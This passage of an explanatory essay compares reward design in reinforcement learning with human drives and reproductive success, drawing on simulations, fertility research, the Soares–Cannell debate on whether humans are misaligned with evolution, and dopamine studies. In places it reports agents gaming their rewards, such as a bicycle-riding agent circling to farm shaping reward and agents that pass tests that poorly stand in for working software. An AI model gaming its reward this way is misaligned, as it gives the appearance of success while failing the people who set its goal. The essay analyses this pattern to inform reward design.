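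Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions here. Under the best one for this version, a hungry agent gets −0.05 on most steps but only −0.01 when a box is half open, which happens just after the agent opens it. Opening a box is therefore mildly rewarding, with or without food inside. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes while the boxes were empty, and they ate at a nearly constant rate from the moment food appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward began to learn that opening boxes leads to food only after food appeared.

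Someone watching the first half of such a life would probably call the behaviour play. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later journal article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, compares it with curiosity in animals. Monkeys work for hours on mechanical puzzles without any reward, and hungry rats will sometimes explore a new space instead of eating, or cross an electrified grid to reach one. If animals liked exploring only because it had once led them to food, the liking would fade when food stopped following, and it doesn't. Children also begin to explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned to connect exploring with food. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution made curiosity a primary reward, and that it differs from hunger only in how directly the rewarded behaviour contributes to reproductive success.

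The reward for opening boxes was useful only because food always arrived eventually. In a world where the boxes stayed empty, an agent with the same reward would keep opening them all its life, since the reward doesn't depend on finding anything. The search found the best reward for the kinds of lives it tested, but that reward may not be the best for other kinds.

The search also needed many of those lives. Testing all 3,240 candidates in the hungry-thirsty world for one lifetime each takes 243 million steps, and testing the 54,000 candidates in the boxes world takes about 1.1 billion, at 20,000 steps per life. Singh and colleagues ran several lives per candidate and repeated them under different settings of the learning algorithm. They searched exhaustively to see what good rewards look like, and they say a better search method could take less computation. But any search of this kind has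 to observe the sparse outcome many times. Whoever designs the dense reward has to learn from that outcome so that the agent doesn't have to. This is practical when a lifetime takes seconds on a computer, but not when the outcome is, say, whether a bridge is still standing after fifty years.

### When evolution sets the goals

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), Ackley and Littman simulated agents living on a grid with plants to eat, predators to avoid and trees to hide in. Agents with enough energy reproduced, and those that starved or met a predator died, without an experimenter scoring the rewards.

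Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, explain that each agent had two small neural networks, which are adjustable formulas that turn inputs into outputs. The agent inherited its evaluation network, which rated its current situation and stayed fixed for life. It also inherited the starting settings of its action network, which chose where to move and changed with experience. After each move, the agent compared its new rating with the previous one, and became more likely to repeat the move if the rating had risen and less likely if it had fallen. An agent born with a high rating for predators would therefore learn to approach them, and would probably die before passing that rating on to offspring.

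Ackley and Littman found that populations with both evolution and learning survived better than those with only one. Mitchell and Forrest add that populations with learning alone did almost as well, and those with evolution alone did much worse.

For decades this was hard to check, because the original paper gave no learning rates, code or measures of variation. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of agent. They also tested agents that used a short list of adjustable if-then rules instead of neural networks. The table gives the average number of steps before a population died out, counting populations still alive at the 2,000-step limit as 2,000.

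| Agents | Neural networks | If-then rules |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Neither, with fixed random settings | 905 | not tested |
| Moving at random | 864 | 864 |

The neural networks finished in the order that Mitchell and Forrest describe, but evolved goals appear to explain less of the result than they did in the original account. Agents that only learned outlasted the fixed networks by 109 steps, although they had inherited nothing from successful ancestors. Adding evolution to learning extended survival by another 61 steps, and some of that gain may have come from inherited behaviour rather than inherited goals. Agents that evolved without learning did worse than agents that moved at random, perhaps partly because the runs were short and gave selection little time to work.

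Ackley and Littman also let one successful population continue far beyond their original time limit. It flourished for a long time, then died out. Mitchell and Forrest describe a genetic change that may help to explain this. In early generations, the genes that made agents rate nearby food highly hardly varied across the population, while the genes for the initial action network varied more. Later this pattern reversed. At first, an agent that didn't like being near food never learned to approach it. Once agents were born approaching food, they did so whether or not they liked it, so mutations that damaged the liking did little harm and could build up. Ackley and Littman used the term *shielding* for this effect, in which good inborn behaviour hides a faulty evaluation from natural selection.

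The *Baldwin effect* is the replacement of learned behaviour by inborn behaviour. It is named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. Mitchell and Forrest illustrate it with a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, in which a creature has 20 switches and gains an advantage only if all of them are set correctly. Only one combination in about a million works, so without learning, nearly all creatures do equally badly and evolution can rarely favour one over another. Now let some creatures flip some of their switches during life and try 1,000 random combinations. A creature born with ten switches set correctly and the other ten open has a 62% chance of finding the answer. Creatures born with more correct switches find it sooner and leave more offspring. Learning therefore turns an all-or-nothing outcome into a graded one, and evolution can then fix the correct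 settings one by one. In Hinton and Nowlan's runs, evolution found fully correct creatures only when learning was possible.

In Ackley and Littman's population, behaviour could still help agents survive after their inherited goals had begun to decay. This is safe only while the inborn behaviour suits the environment. If the food moved or a new predator arrived, agents would have to learn again, and their decayed goals would reward the wrong behaviour. This evidence comes from a single population, and Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

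### Motives that are wrong in useful ways

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, ran more controlled experiments, with ten simulations for each combination of agent and world. Each of their three worlds has sixteen situations and four actions. Being in a situation adds −1, 0 or +1 to the agent's fitness, but the agent never learns these numbers. As in Ackley and Littman's design, it inherits a fixed network that evaluates situations, and it uses these evaluations to train another network that picks actions.

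Learning reliably helped in only one of the three worlds. After 200 generations there, agents with purely inborn behaviour averaged a fitness of 0.44, while learners with enough experience averaged 0.63. In the easiest world, the inborn agents averaged 0.69 and the learners 0.63, a difference that could be due to chance. Learners start at a disadvantage because the mistakes they make while learning lower their fitness.

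Batali and Grundy attribute the difference to how well the problem splits into two parts. An agent that learns can inherit knowledge of which situations are good and work out for itself which actions lead to them. In the world where learning helped, both parts were fairly easy, but an inborn list of the right action for every situation was hard to evolve. In the other two worlds, the separate parts were about as hard as the whole problem or harder. This limits what we can generalize from the hungry-thirsty result, because the useful inherited knowledge in that world, that thirst is bad, was very simple.

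Even the successful evaluations were inaccurate. In the world where learning helped, their correlation with true fitness rose to only about 0.7, but Batali and Grundy show that some of the errors were useful. One evolved agent gave high ratings to three situations worth 0. From situation 12, the agent can reach only situation 13, worth −1, and situations 14 and 15, worth 0. The learning rule treats any rating above 0.5 as a success and anything else as a failure, so if only situations worth +1 were rated above 0.5, every action available from situation 12 would count as a failure. The evolved agent rated situation 14 at 0.745, so it learned to go there and avoid situation 13.

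A different kind of agent learned to predict which situation would follow each action. Over the generations, its predictions became slightly less accurate while its fitness rose, even though each generation learned from the true results. One such agent treated the sixteen situations as eight by merging pairs that were worth the same. Batali and Grundy saw no benefit from accuracy in any of their worlds, although they call their conclusions provisional because the worlds were so simple.

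In one of Ackley and Littman's control experiments, which also bears on shielding, agents inherited no behaviour, so each had to learn how to act from a random start. In one of the designs, the evaluations then evolved to be more accurate than before, although the agents did much worse overall. This fits their explanation, in which selection keeps inherited goals accurate when behaviour depends on them.

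### Rewarding the wrong part of fitness

A reward that leaves out part of fitness can also do harm. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) rewarded simulated agents for gaining energy and found that learning made the agents less likely to mate. Energy helped an agent survive, but surviving alone doesn't produce offspring, so learning worked against evolution. Adding a separate reward for mating solved the problem. Singh and colleagues' agents couldn't have gone wrong this way, because their fitness was the number of times they ate.

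One could instead try to make the reward match fitness. Rosseau and colleagues (2025) did this for groups of learning agents by giving each agent a set of genes and rewarding it for the payoffs of others in proportion to the genes they shared. They tested this in networks of agents playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by being selfish but both do better if both cooperate. In line with Hamilton's rule, agents learned to help when the partner's gain, multiplied by the share of genes they had in common, was greater than the helper's own loss.

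This reward is both dense and close to inclusive fitness only because the payoffs arrive as soon as the players have moved. If the payoffs were grandchildren, copying them into the reward would make it as sparse as inclusive fitness.

A reward could also change while agents are using it. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) combines reinforcement learning with a simplified evolutionary process to do this. People can write good reward functions for tasks with clear goals, such as getting the highest score in a game, but it is much harder to write one in advance for an environment that keeps changing. An evolving reward might solve the problem of the empty boxes, since agents that kept opening them could lose out to others that stopped. But the correction would be slow, because it would still depend on differences in survival or reproduction, which take time to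 appear.

### Extra reward that an agent can't farm

The thirst penalty helped only within a narrow range, and finding that range took thousands of trials. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that one kind of extra reward never changes which policy is best, however large it is. It is called *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might express how close the situation seems to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

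F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ is the discount factor from the formula for the return, and F is now the extra reward rather than fitness. The agent gains reward when it moves to a state with higher potential and loses reward when it moves back down.

Suppose that A, B and C have potentials of 0, 5 and 10, and that γ is 1. An agent that travels from A to B to C and back to A receives rewards of 5, 5 and −10. These add up to zero, so the agent gains no net reward by repeating the loop. With γ = 0.99, the three rewards are 4.95, 4.9 and −10. Discounting the second by 0.99 and the third by 0.99² gives 4.95 + 4.851 − 9.801, which is again zero.

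The general proof takes one more step. Over n moves, the potentials of all the situations in between cancel, so the discounted extra reward adds up to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as n grows, leaving −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started, which its choices can't affect, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy is still the best. In tasks that end, the designer also has to set the potential of the final state to zero. Otherwise, an agent could gain by finishing in a state with a high potential instead of at the goal.

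Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Because they rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away, it learned to ride in circles near the starting point. In the example above, this would be like giving rewards of 5 and 5 for the first two moves and nothing for the return, so that every lap earned 10. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any extra reward that can't be written in the potential-based form changes the best policy in some environment.

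The thirst penalty can't be written that way, because it applies on every step the agent stays thirsty. One could replace it with a potential of 0.4 when the agent is not thirsty and 0 when it is. The agent would then gain about 0.4 by drinking and lose 0.4 when thirst returned. Raising the potential to 4 would make the reward for each drink ten times as large, but the best policy would still be the one that ate the most, because the agent would gain nothing overall from drinking and getting thirsty again.

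### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the best policy, which an agent with a limited life may never find. In the earlier maze, where the potential rises as the straight-line distance to the exit shrinks, an agent in the dead end nearest the exit loses reward by walking back out. It would regain that reward on the way to the exit, but it can't learn this until it finds the way there. An agent that explores little could spend its whole life in the dead end, although it would do better to leave. With a well-chosen potential, the same agent might reach the exit much sooner than it would without one. The theorem applies equally to both potentials, so a designer can't use it to choose between them.

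For a short-lived learner, a reward that changes the best policy could work better than one that doesn't. Singh and colleagues ranked rewards by how much their agents ate over 75,000 steps, including the time spent learning, whereas Ng, Harada and Russell guarantee only that an agent that learns perfectly will end up with the right policy. A designer may reasonably accept some risk of distorting the goal to get useful behaviour within a limited time, and developers who reward language models step by step face the same choice. But the designer then has to check the penalty against the outcome, as the narrow peak at 0.04 shows.

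The theorem also takes the original reward as given. If passing a set of tests is a poor substitute for working software, potential-based shaping will still preserve the best way of passing the tests. Preserving the best policy also doesn't determine what an agent comes to value along the way. A piano student whose teacher praises each improvement may come to love either music or praise.

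## How well do human drives still track reproductive success?

People lived by foraging for most of human history, and nobody can now determine which of them left the most descendants. Anthropologists instead study more recent societies without modern medicine or widespread contraception, which offer the nearest available check on whether human drives served reproduction in something like the conditions that shaped them. They have closely examined men's pursuit of status, among other drives.

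### Status and children in non-industrial societies

*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016), the largest comparison, combined 288 statistical results from 46 studies. Each result related a measure of men's status (size or strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence) to a measure of their reproductive success, such as number of wives, births or surviving children. The overall correlation was 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.31).

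The link between status and reproductive success is weak. It accounts for less than 4% of the variation between men, and a researcher would need data on about 215 men to have an 80% chance of detecting it. No forager could have noticed it from his own life, which fits the economists' argument that people have too few children to learn from. Selection acts on many men over many generations, so it could still favour a desire for status that gave such a small advantage.

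In societies where men may have several wives, a man's status correlated at about 0.30 with his number of surviving children, but at only 0.08 with how likely his children were to survive. Von Rueden and Jaeggi conclude that status helped men mainly by bringing them more matings and births. The correlation was no weaker among foragers (0.18) than among horticulturalists (0.17) or farmers (0.18), although the researchers had expected it to be, since foragers tend to be more egalitarian. It was 0.29 among herders, but that figure rests on only 15 results.

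For males of other primate species, the same method gave a correlation between rank and mating success of 0.80 on a transformed scale, or about 0.66 as an ordinary correlation. This figure is based on matings rather than surviving young, so the gap between humans and other primates may be smaller than it looks.

What earns respect varies from place to place. Among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, men gain prestige through hunting, public speaking and leadership, and now also through skills for dealing with markets and towns, according to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*. Prestigious Tsimane men have more children within marriage, and fewer of those children die. A man who wants respect can learn from his neighbours what to pursue, and pursuing it will still tend to help his family as long as his neighbours respect things that help families.

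But these studies measured men's status, not how much they wanted it. Causation may also run partly the other way, since having many grown sons can increase a man's influence.

### Fewer children amid plenty

In small-scale societies, richer men usually have more children. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* notes that this link often disappears or reverses among people who depend on markets. Birth rates also fell in whole countries as they grew richer. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* reports that in most of Europe, births fell from more than five per mother to fewer than three between the late nineteenth century and about 1970. Biologists find this puzzling because animals usually breed more when they have more to eat.

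Demographers measure fertility with the *total fertility rate*, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if she gave birth at the current rates for each age. The world rate was almost 5 in 1950, according to IntelliNews' *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level* (2026). The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts it at 3.31 in 1990 and 2.25 in 2024.

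A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to replace itself, since some children die young and slightly more boys than girls are born. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate the world's current replacement rate at 2.20. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* reports that they calculate actual fertility in 2026 to be at most 2.19, compared with a UN projection of 2.23. They concede that measurement error could be larger than the gap between 2.19 and 2.20. Very low fertility is also no longer confined to rich countries. In 2025 the rate was 0.87 in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia.

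South Korea has had the lowest fertility rate of any country. It fell to 0.72 in 2023 and has since recovered a little. The final official figure for 2025 was 0.8, with 0.63 in Seoul, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) reports that the rate was 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026 and that September was the 27th month in a row in which births rose from a year earlier. At a constant rate of 0.8, a hundred women would have about 39 daughters, who would have about 15 daughters of their own.

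South Koreans' ideal number of children averaged 1.89 in a 2024 government survey, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea’s birthrate, the world’s lowest, rises again*. The population would shrink slightly even if everyone had the number they wanted, but most of the shortfall from replacement level comes from people having fewer children than they want.

### Sex without births, and other explanations

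Contraception is the most obvious way a drive can lose its connection to reproduction. One estimate from the economic work on drives is that a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2% of the time. At that rate, a couple who have sex 100 times a year would wait about six months, on average, for an encounter that leads to a birth. With a contraceptive that prevents 99% of those births, they would wait about fifty years. The contraceptive changes the first link, between reproductive success and the reward, but not the couple's desire or pleasure.

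Love of one's own baby can't easily offset the effect of contraception on reproduction, because most of that love develops after the baby is born. Couples who use contraception may never come to feel it, even though they would have adored the child.

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, a review of the evolutionary hypotheses, lists this explanation as "adaptive lag", the idea that selection has not shaped people to choose the best family size, because this was never necessary. But adaptive lag can't be the full explanation, because European fertility began to fall about a century before the contraceptive pill. Couples were already limiting births by older methods, and they must have had reasons to.

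Birth rates fell partly because more children survived. A couple needs four births to raise two children if half of all children die, but only two if nearly all survive. This could explain a fall from five births to two or three, but not a fall to 0.8.

Raising each child also takes more of parents' resources than it used to. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* points out that children in modern economies no longer help to produce food and need long schooling before they can earn, and that parents have fewer relatives nearby to help. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) add in *Evolutionary approach to below replacement fertility* that schooling and job training came to pay off more for women as well as men, and that people delay having children to buy consumer goods.

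The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan connects these costs to status. *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness* (Goodman, Koupil and Lawson, 2012) summarizes his argument that selection led people to seek wealth and status, and to weigh having children against them, because wealth and status used to predict whether one's children would survive and reproduce. In a modern economy, parents can spend almost without limit on a child's prospects, while nearly every child survives anyway. Parents who respond to the old motives will therefore have fewer children and invest more in each. If Kaplan is right, the desire for status, which once slightly increased the number of children a man had, now leads people to have fewer.

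Social norms could spread any of these changes further, since a couple whose friends have one child may feel that one is normal. The Korean statistics ministry attributes the recent rise in births partly to friendlier attitudes towards having children, along with more marriages and a larger population in their thirties. Having more people in their thirties raises the number of births more than the rate per woman. *Current global status of male reproductive health* adds two possible biological causes of low birth rates, pollutants that harm fertility and weaker selection against genes that reduce it. Neither could easily have reversed within three years, so the Korean recovery suggests that much of the very low rate there came from people's circumstances and choices.

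Nobody has yet shown how much each cause contributes to the decline. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick considered housing costs, economic uncertainty, government policy, norms and smartphones, and found that none could account for a decline so large and widespread. They suggest, in what they label speculation, that modern societies make large families more expensive and reduce the drawbacks of childlessness.

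### Do small families pay off later?

Low fertility might still serve reproduction if a few well-provided children left more descendants. Many evolutionary demographers have taken this idea seriously, and it can be true under the right conditions. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* used church registers covering three generations of Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and found evidence that having more children meant that each fared worse.

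However, the advantage per child has to be large. Suppose one couple has two children and another has four, and each of the four has 1.8 children on average, giving the second couple 7.2 grandchildren. To match this, the first couple's two children would need to average 3.6 children each. Better schooling would have to double the number of children they have, but in modern societies it tends to go with later births.

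Kaplan and colleagues looked for such an effect among men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, they planned to interview a representative sample of 750 Anglo and Hispanic men over 50, most of whom would have finished having children. Goodman and colleagues describe the sample in the resulting 1995 study, *Fertility and Fitness among Albuquerque Men*, as opportunistic, drawn from men at service stations. They count it among several studies in which children from small families gained in education or wealth, but were no more likely to survive and had no more children of their own. If that is so, men with more children also end up with more grandchildren. The study did not look beyond grandchildren, and a benefit could in principle appear later, once wealth had built up over several generations.

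Goodman and colleagues followed families for longer. They started with 14,192 babies born at the Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 and traced nearly all of them through parish and national records. After excluding emigrants, they followed the biological descendants of the remaining 13,672 people to the end of 2009. By then, all of the grandchildren and some of the great-grandchildren had been born.

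To compare families at different stages, they estimated each person's long-term fitness from the descendants alive in 2009:

fitness = sum over living descendants of (expected further children × relatedness)

Relatedness is ½ for a child, ¼ for a grandchild and ⅛ for a great-grandchild. A granddaughter likely to have two more children therefore adds ½. A daughter past childbearing adds nothing, because her contribution now comes through her own descendants.

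People from families of one or two children scored a third of a standard deviation higher in school marks than those from families of seven or more. They were also more likely to enter university and had higher incomes, and part of the benefit reached their grandchildren. The benefit was largest in families that were already well off. But long-term fitness rose linearly with the number of children people had themselves, with a correlation of 0.84. If a moderate number of children had been best, fitness would have fallen among the largest families, but it kept rising.

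Some of that correlation is automatic, since people without children have no descendants. The linear relationship is better evidence, because it also holds among people with two, four or six children. It makes the usual argument that small families are a reproductive strategy hard to defend for this population.

Goodman and colleagues suggest that the social benefits of a small family may be larger outside Sweden, which has an unusually strong welfare state. Four generations are also too few to rule out a benefit that depends on rare disasters. If a famine once in three hundred years killed mostly the poor, lineages that had stayed small and rich might end up with more descendants, but nobody in the Uppsala records lived through such a disaster. The measure also leaves out help to nieces and nephews, which counts towards inclusive fitness.

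In Kaplan's account, parents still pursue something that used to bring them more descendants. In the Swedish records, it leads to better school marks for their descendants rather than to more descendants.

### Is selection now favouring people who want children?

If people who want more children have more of them and pass on that wish, the wish should become more common. The Swedish data support one part of this argument, that people with more children leave more descendants. The rest depends on how strongly the wish affects behaviour and how heritable it is, but Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data.

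Research on current selection has mostly looked at other traits. According to Goodman and colleagues, one of its most consistent findings is that selection favors men and women who have their first child earlier, in both traditional and modern populations. They also cite a study of American women in which researchers found selection for shorter height, lower cholesterol and lower blood pressure, and described the process as slow and gradual.

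A standard formula from genetics gives a sense of how slow selection for wanting children might be:

R = h²S

R is the change in a trait's average after one generation. S is the average among parents, counting each parent once per child, minus the average for everyone. The *heritability* h² is the share of the variation between people that parents can pass on through their genes.

Suppose that the number of children people want has a standard deviation of 1, that each additional child wanted leads to half an additional birth, and that the average person has 1.7 children, as in the Uppsala cohort. The selection differential, S, is then 0.5 / 1.7, or about 0.29. With a heritability of 0.2, the average number of children wanted rises by about 0.06 per generation, and the average number born by about 0.03. Raising births from 1.7 to 2.1 would take about 14 generations, or some 370 years. Doubling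 the heritability would halve the time. These inputs are illustrative, but quite different ones would still give a response over centuries, whereas the Korean fertility rate rose from 0.72 to 0.9 in about three years.

The Uppsala cohort also provides limited evidence on whether large families pass on a strong wish for children, through genes or upbringing. If they did, people who grew up in them should have had many more children. Those from families of seven or more had only 0.05 standard deviations more children than those from families of one or two, and the confidence interval included zero. Higher mortality in large families hid part of the difference. The wish may also affect family size more now that people have better control over births, so heritability measured in one period may not hold in another.

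When fertility is below replacement, having children earlier helps a lineage only if it also means having more of them. Suppose two lineages both average 1.7 children per woman, where 2.1 would keep their numbers steady. Each generation is then about 81% the size of the last. A lineage with a new generation every 25 years falls to about 43% of its size in a century, while one with a new generation every 33 years falls to about 53%.

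### Scoring the record

Writers on AI have drawn opposite lessons from this history, and they also disagree about what happened to people. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue about the dispute, quotes the passage by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that helped start it. Soares writes that once people were clever enough to reason about inclusive fitness, they didn't start eating or having sex to increase it. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food and told them to calculate fitness instead.

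Soares tests motives by asking what people would accept on reflection. In one thought experiment, someone offers to replace your pleasure in beautiful scenery with a calculation that guides you to safe, fertile places more reliably, and to make you attractive enough to offset any resulting loss of mates. A person who wanted fitness above all would accept, but Soares expects most people to refuse. He also asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children somehow came to live without DNA. He grants that people care a great deal about having and raising children, but he thinks they love the children and not their genes.

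Jacob Cannell replies in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that only the score matters, which he takes to be something like the number of copies of human genes. He puts humans more than 10,000 times above a typical species of great ape. He argues that if intelligence had broken the connection between drives and reproduction, clever species would have stopped breeding and died out, and archaeologists would be finding the ruins of their cities. He also thinks Soares underestimates how closely people's motives match fitness. He points out that noble families cared about bloodlines, and says a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin wanted something very close to fitness.

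Population growth doesn't show that each person's drives track fitness well. Human numbers grew enormously while births per woman fell, because many more children survived. People had learned to grow more food and prevent disease, mostly because they disliked hunger and loved their families. Those drives increased the population, even as the same people chose to have fewer children than they could have raised.

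A commenter called TekhneMakre also objected to Cannell's measure, pointing out that selection favours genes that become more common *relative to* their rivals, whatever happens to the total. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5% more children than other people have, but lowers everyone's fertility as it spreads, by 20% once everybody carries it. Carriers always have more children than non-carriers, so the gene takes over, and the population ends up with 16% fewer births per person than it began with. The gene would count as a failure on Cannell's measure even though it had replaced its rivals.

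Cannell correctly answers that selection also acts between groups and species, and that a gene that destroys its population disappears with it, but TekhneMakre replies that selection within species has far more effect. The relative measure also fits how biologists study selection in people. By that measure, a Swede who could have raised four children but stopped at one did badly, even while the human population was growing.

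| What one measures | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of humans | Other great apes | Far ahead |
| Births per woman, worldwide | Replacement | About level |
| A person's share of later generations | What that person could have achieved | Usually far below |
| What people want for its own sake | Wanting inclusive fitness itself | Rarely a match |

Cannell relies mainly on the first row and Soares on the last. Cannell is describing tracking in behaviour and Soares tracking in motive, so both can be right. The middle rows also concern behaviour, but they support Cannell much less clearly than the first does.

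In the comments on Cannell's post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tried to separate the claims. He thinks everyone should agree that an agent shaped by some target can come to want that target, but won't necessarily. Most people have never heard of inclusive fitness, and many who have heard of it and know that donating sperm or eggs would raise theirs still don't donate. But among billions of people, someone probably does want to maximize it. Byrnes also accepts Cannell's point that humans have so far done much better than failing to reproduce altogether.

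Byrnes doubts the further step from wanting something correlated with a target to achieving a lot of the target. He says that whether this step holds depends on the target, what the agent wants, and how the agent learns, and that it can fail spectacularly as agents gain the power to create conditions unlike any they have faced before.

Status was weakly associated with reproductive success across 33 non-industrial societies. In Sweden, however, parents who had fewer children secured higher standing for them but ended up with fewer descendants. Wanting children is much closer to wanting reproductive success than wanting status is, yet South Koreans say they want nearly two children on average and have fewer than one. A person can sincerely want something close to fitness and still achieve little of it, because that desire competes with others.

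Byrnes and Cannell disagree most about the future. Byrnes imagines people copying their minds onto computers and giving up biological bodies. Fitness would then fall to zero if it means copies of physical DNA. Cannell objects that this hasn't happened, so it can't count as evidence, and that computers might store and multiply the same genetic information anyway. Byrnes replies that the past can't settle which of these outcomes would count as success. One would expect the same history whether evolution favoured copies of physical DNA or copies of the same information in any form, because until now the two have always been copied together.

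If the whole world had South Korea's 2025 fertility rate and kept it, the population would fall from eight billion to about a million in nine generations. Cannell expects selection to prevent anything like this, because genes that lead people to want descendants would spread if people's other drives too often failed to produce children. One commenter doubts this because, if such a wish were easy to evolve, people would have evolved it long ago. But the wish would have changed few decisions before reliable contraception, which weakens the objection. The commenter also argues, more convincingly, that customs and technology now change within decades and can undo in one generation what selection has built up over ten.

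## How closely do a person's values follow the rewards they were learned from?

Fertility records show how far human drives have drifted from reproduction, but not how a drive turns into love of a particular dish, person or cause. This second step happens within a single lifetime. Psychologists and neuroscientists have studied its simplest version closely, mostly in rats and mice.

### From the reward to its predictor

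Suppose a child hears an ice-cream van's bell for the first time and gets an ice cream a minute later. The sweetness is a primary reward, and it comes as a surprise. Researchers call the difference between the reward someone gets and the reward they expected the *reward prediction error*. Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, uses a classic formula for how the bell gains value from it:

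new V = V + α(R − V)

V is the value of the bell, R is the reward, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. If R is 1 and α is 0.2, the bell is worth 0.2 after the first ice cream, 0.36 after the second and 0.89 after the tenth. By then the child expects the ice cream, so each new one adds little to the bell's value.

The psychologist Leon Kamin found that surprise matters for learning. He trained rats until one cue fully predicted an outcome, then presented a second cue alongside it. The rats learned nothing about the second cue, even though the outcome followed it too. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, explain that this effect, called *blocking*, ruled out the idea that animals simply connect whatever happens close together.

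The AI researchers Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the formula so that it works from moment to moment:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is any reward that arrives at that moment, and γ is the discount factor, which is close to 1 over such a short wait. Once the child has learned what the bell means, an unexpected bell produces an error of about +1, because the child goes from expecting nothing to expecting an ice cream. The ice cream then produces an error of about 0, but if the van has sold out, the error is −1.

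Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported in *A neural substrate of prediction and reward* (1997) that 55% to 80% of the dopamine neurons they recorded in macaques fired more for an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not change their firing when a reward came as expected. Animals normally learn little about a new cue if another cue already predicts the reward, an effect called blocking. Later experimenters artificially activated dopamine neurons in rats and found that the rats then learned about these blocked cues.

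Neuroscientists still argue about the theory. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, dopamine also supports learning when there is no reward, and some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of similar size. They expect researchers either to improve the standard model substantially or to abandon it.

One recent challenge concerns how frequent a signal has to be. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) taught thirsty mice that a brief tone predicted sugar water, and varied only the wait before the next tone. Multiplying the wait by the number of pairings gives a rough total time.

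| Wait between pairings | Pairings before the mice learned | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |

Mice that got a tenth as many rewards learned about ten times as much from each, so both groups learned about the same amount overall. Belrose's point that people learn values from dense, repeated feedback therefore needs some care, because more repetition doesn't always produce more learning. But the sugar water always came little more than a second after the tone, so the experiment didn't test learning from delayed rewards. Learning per reward also can't keep rising in proportion to the wait between rewards, because with waits much longer than an hour and a half, mice would have to learn from less than one pairing of tone and sugar water.

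### Wanting the predictor for its own sake

A child who runs towards an ice cream van's bell may want only the ice cream. Experimenters can test whether an animal wants a cue for its own sake by spoiling the reward it predicts. Rigoli describes an experiment in which Parkinson and colleagues taught rats that a cue predicted sugar water, then gave them sugar water with a chemical that made them ill. The rats no longer had a reason to want the sugar water, but they still pressed a lever that produced only the cue. They had come to want the cue for its own sake, and not only as a means to sugar water. A cue that animals will work for in this way is called a *conditioned reinforcer*.

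Cues can also gain value from other cues. In another experiment, rats learned that a light predicted food and later that a tone predicted the light. After the experimenters devalued the food, the rats stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. Rigoli concludes that learned rewards depend less on the original reward the more steps they are removed from it. However, this experiment measured automatic responses, and nobody has repeated it with rats that have to work for the tone.

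The order of learning also matters. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, rats learned that a neutral cue led to a second cue, and that the second cue led to sugar pellets. Rats that learned about the sugar first would later press a lever for the first cue, but those that learned the link between the cues first would not, although the first cue predicted sugar just as well. Knowing that something leads to a reward is evidently not enough to make it valuable. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens only the thoughts that led to it.

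Conditioned reinforcers can sustain effort when primary rewards are rare. *Nicotine enhances the ability of cues to control behavior* describes mice that had to respond about 11 times, on average, for a one-second light and sound that they associated with sugar. They got sugar only after every fourth cue, or about 44 responses. Rigoli suggests that evolution favoured this kind of learning because planning every action back to food or safety would take too much computation. But an animal may keep pursuing a cue after it has stopped leading to reward.

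### Why some values fade and others last

The same formula describes how a learned reward loses its value. If the van keeps ringing its bell but never sells ice cream again, R is 0, and a value of 1 falls to about 0.11 after ten bells. Psychologists call this *extinction*. Singh and colleagues note that the primary reward must follow the learned one often enough to prevent extinction, whereas curiosity needs no such support because it is itself a primary reward.

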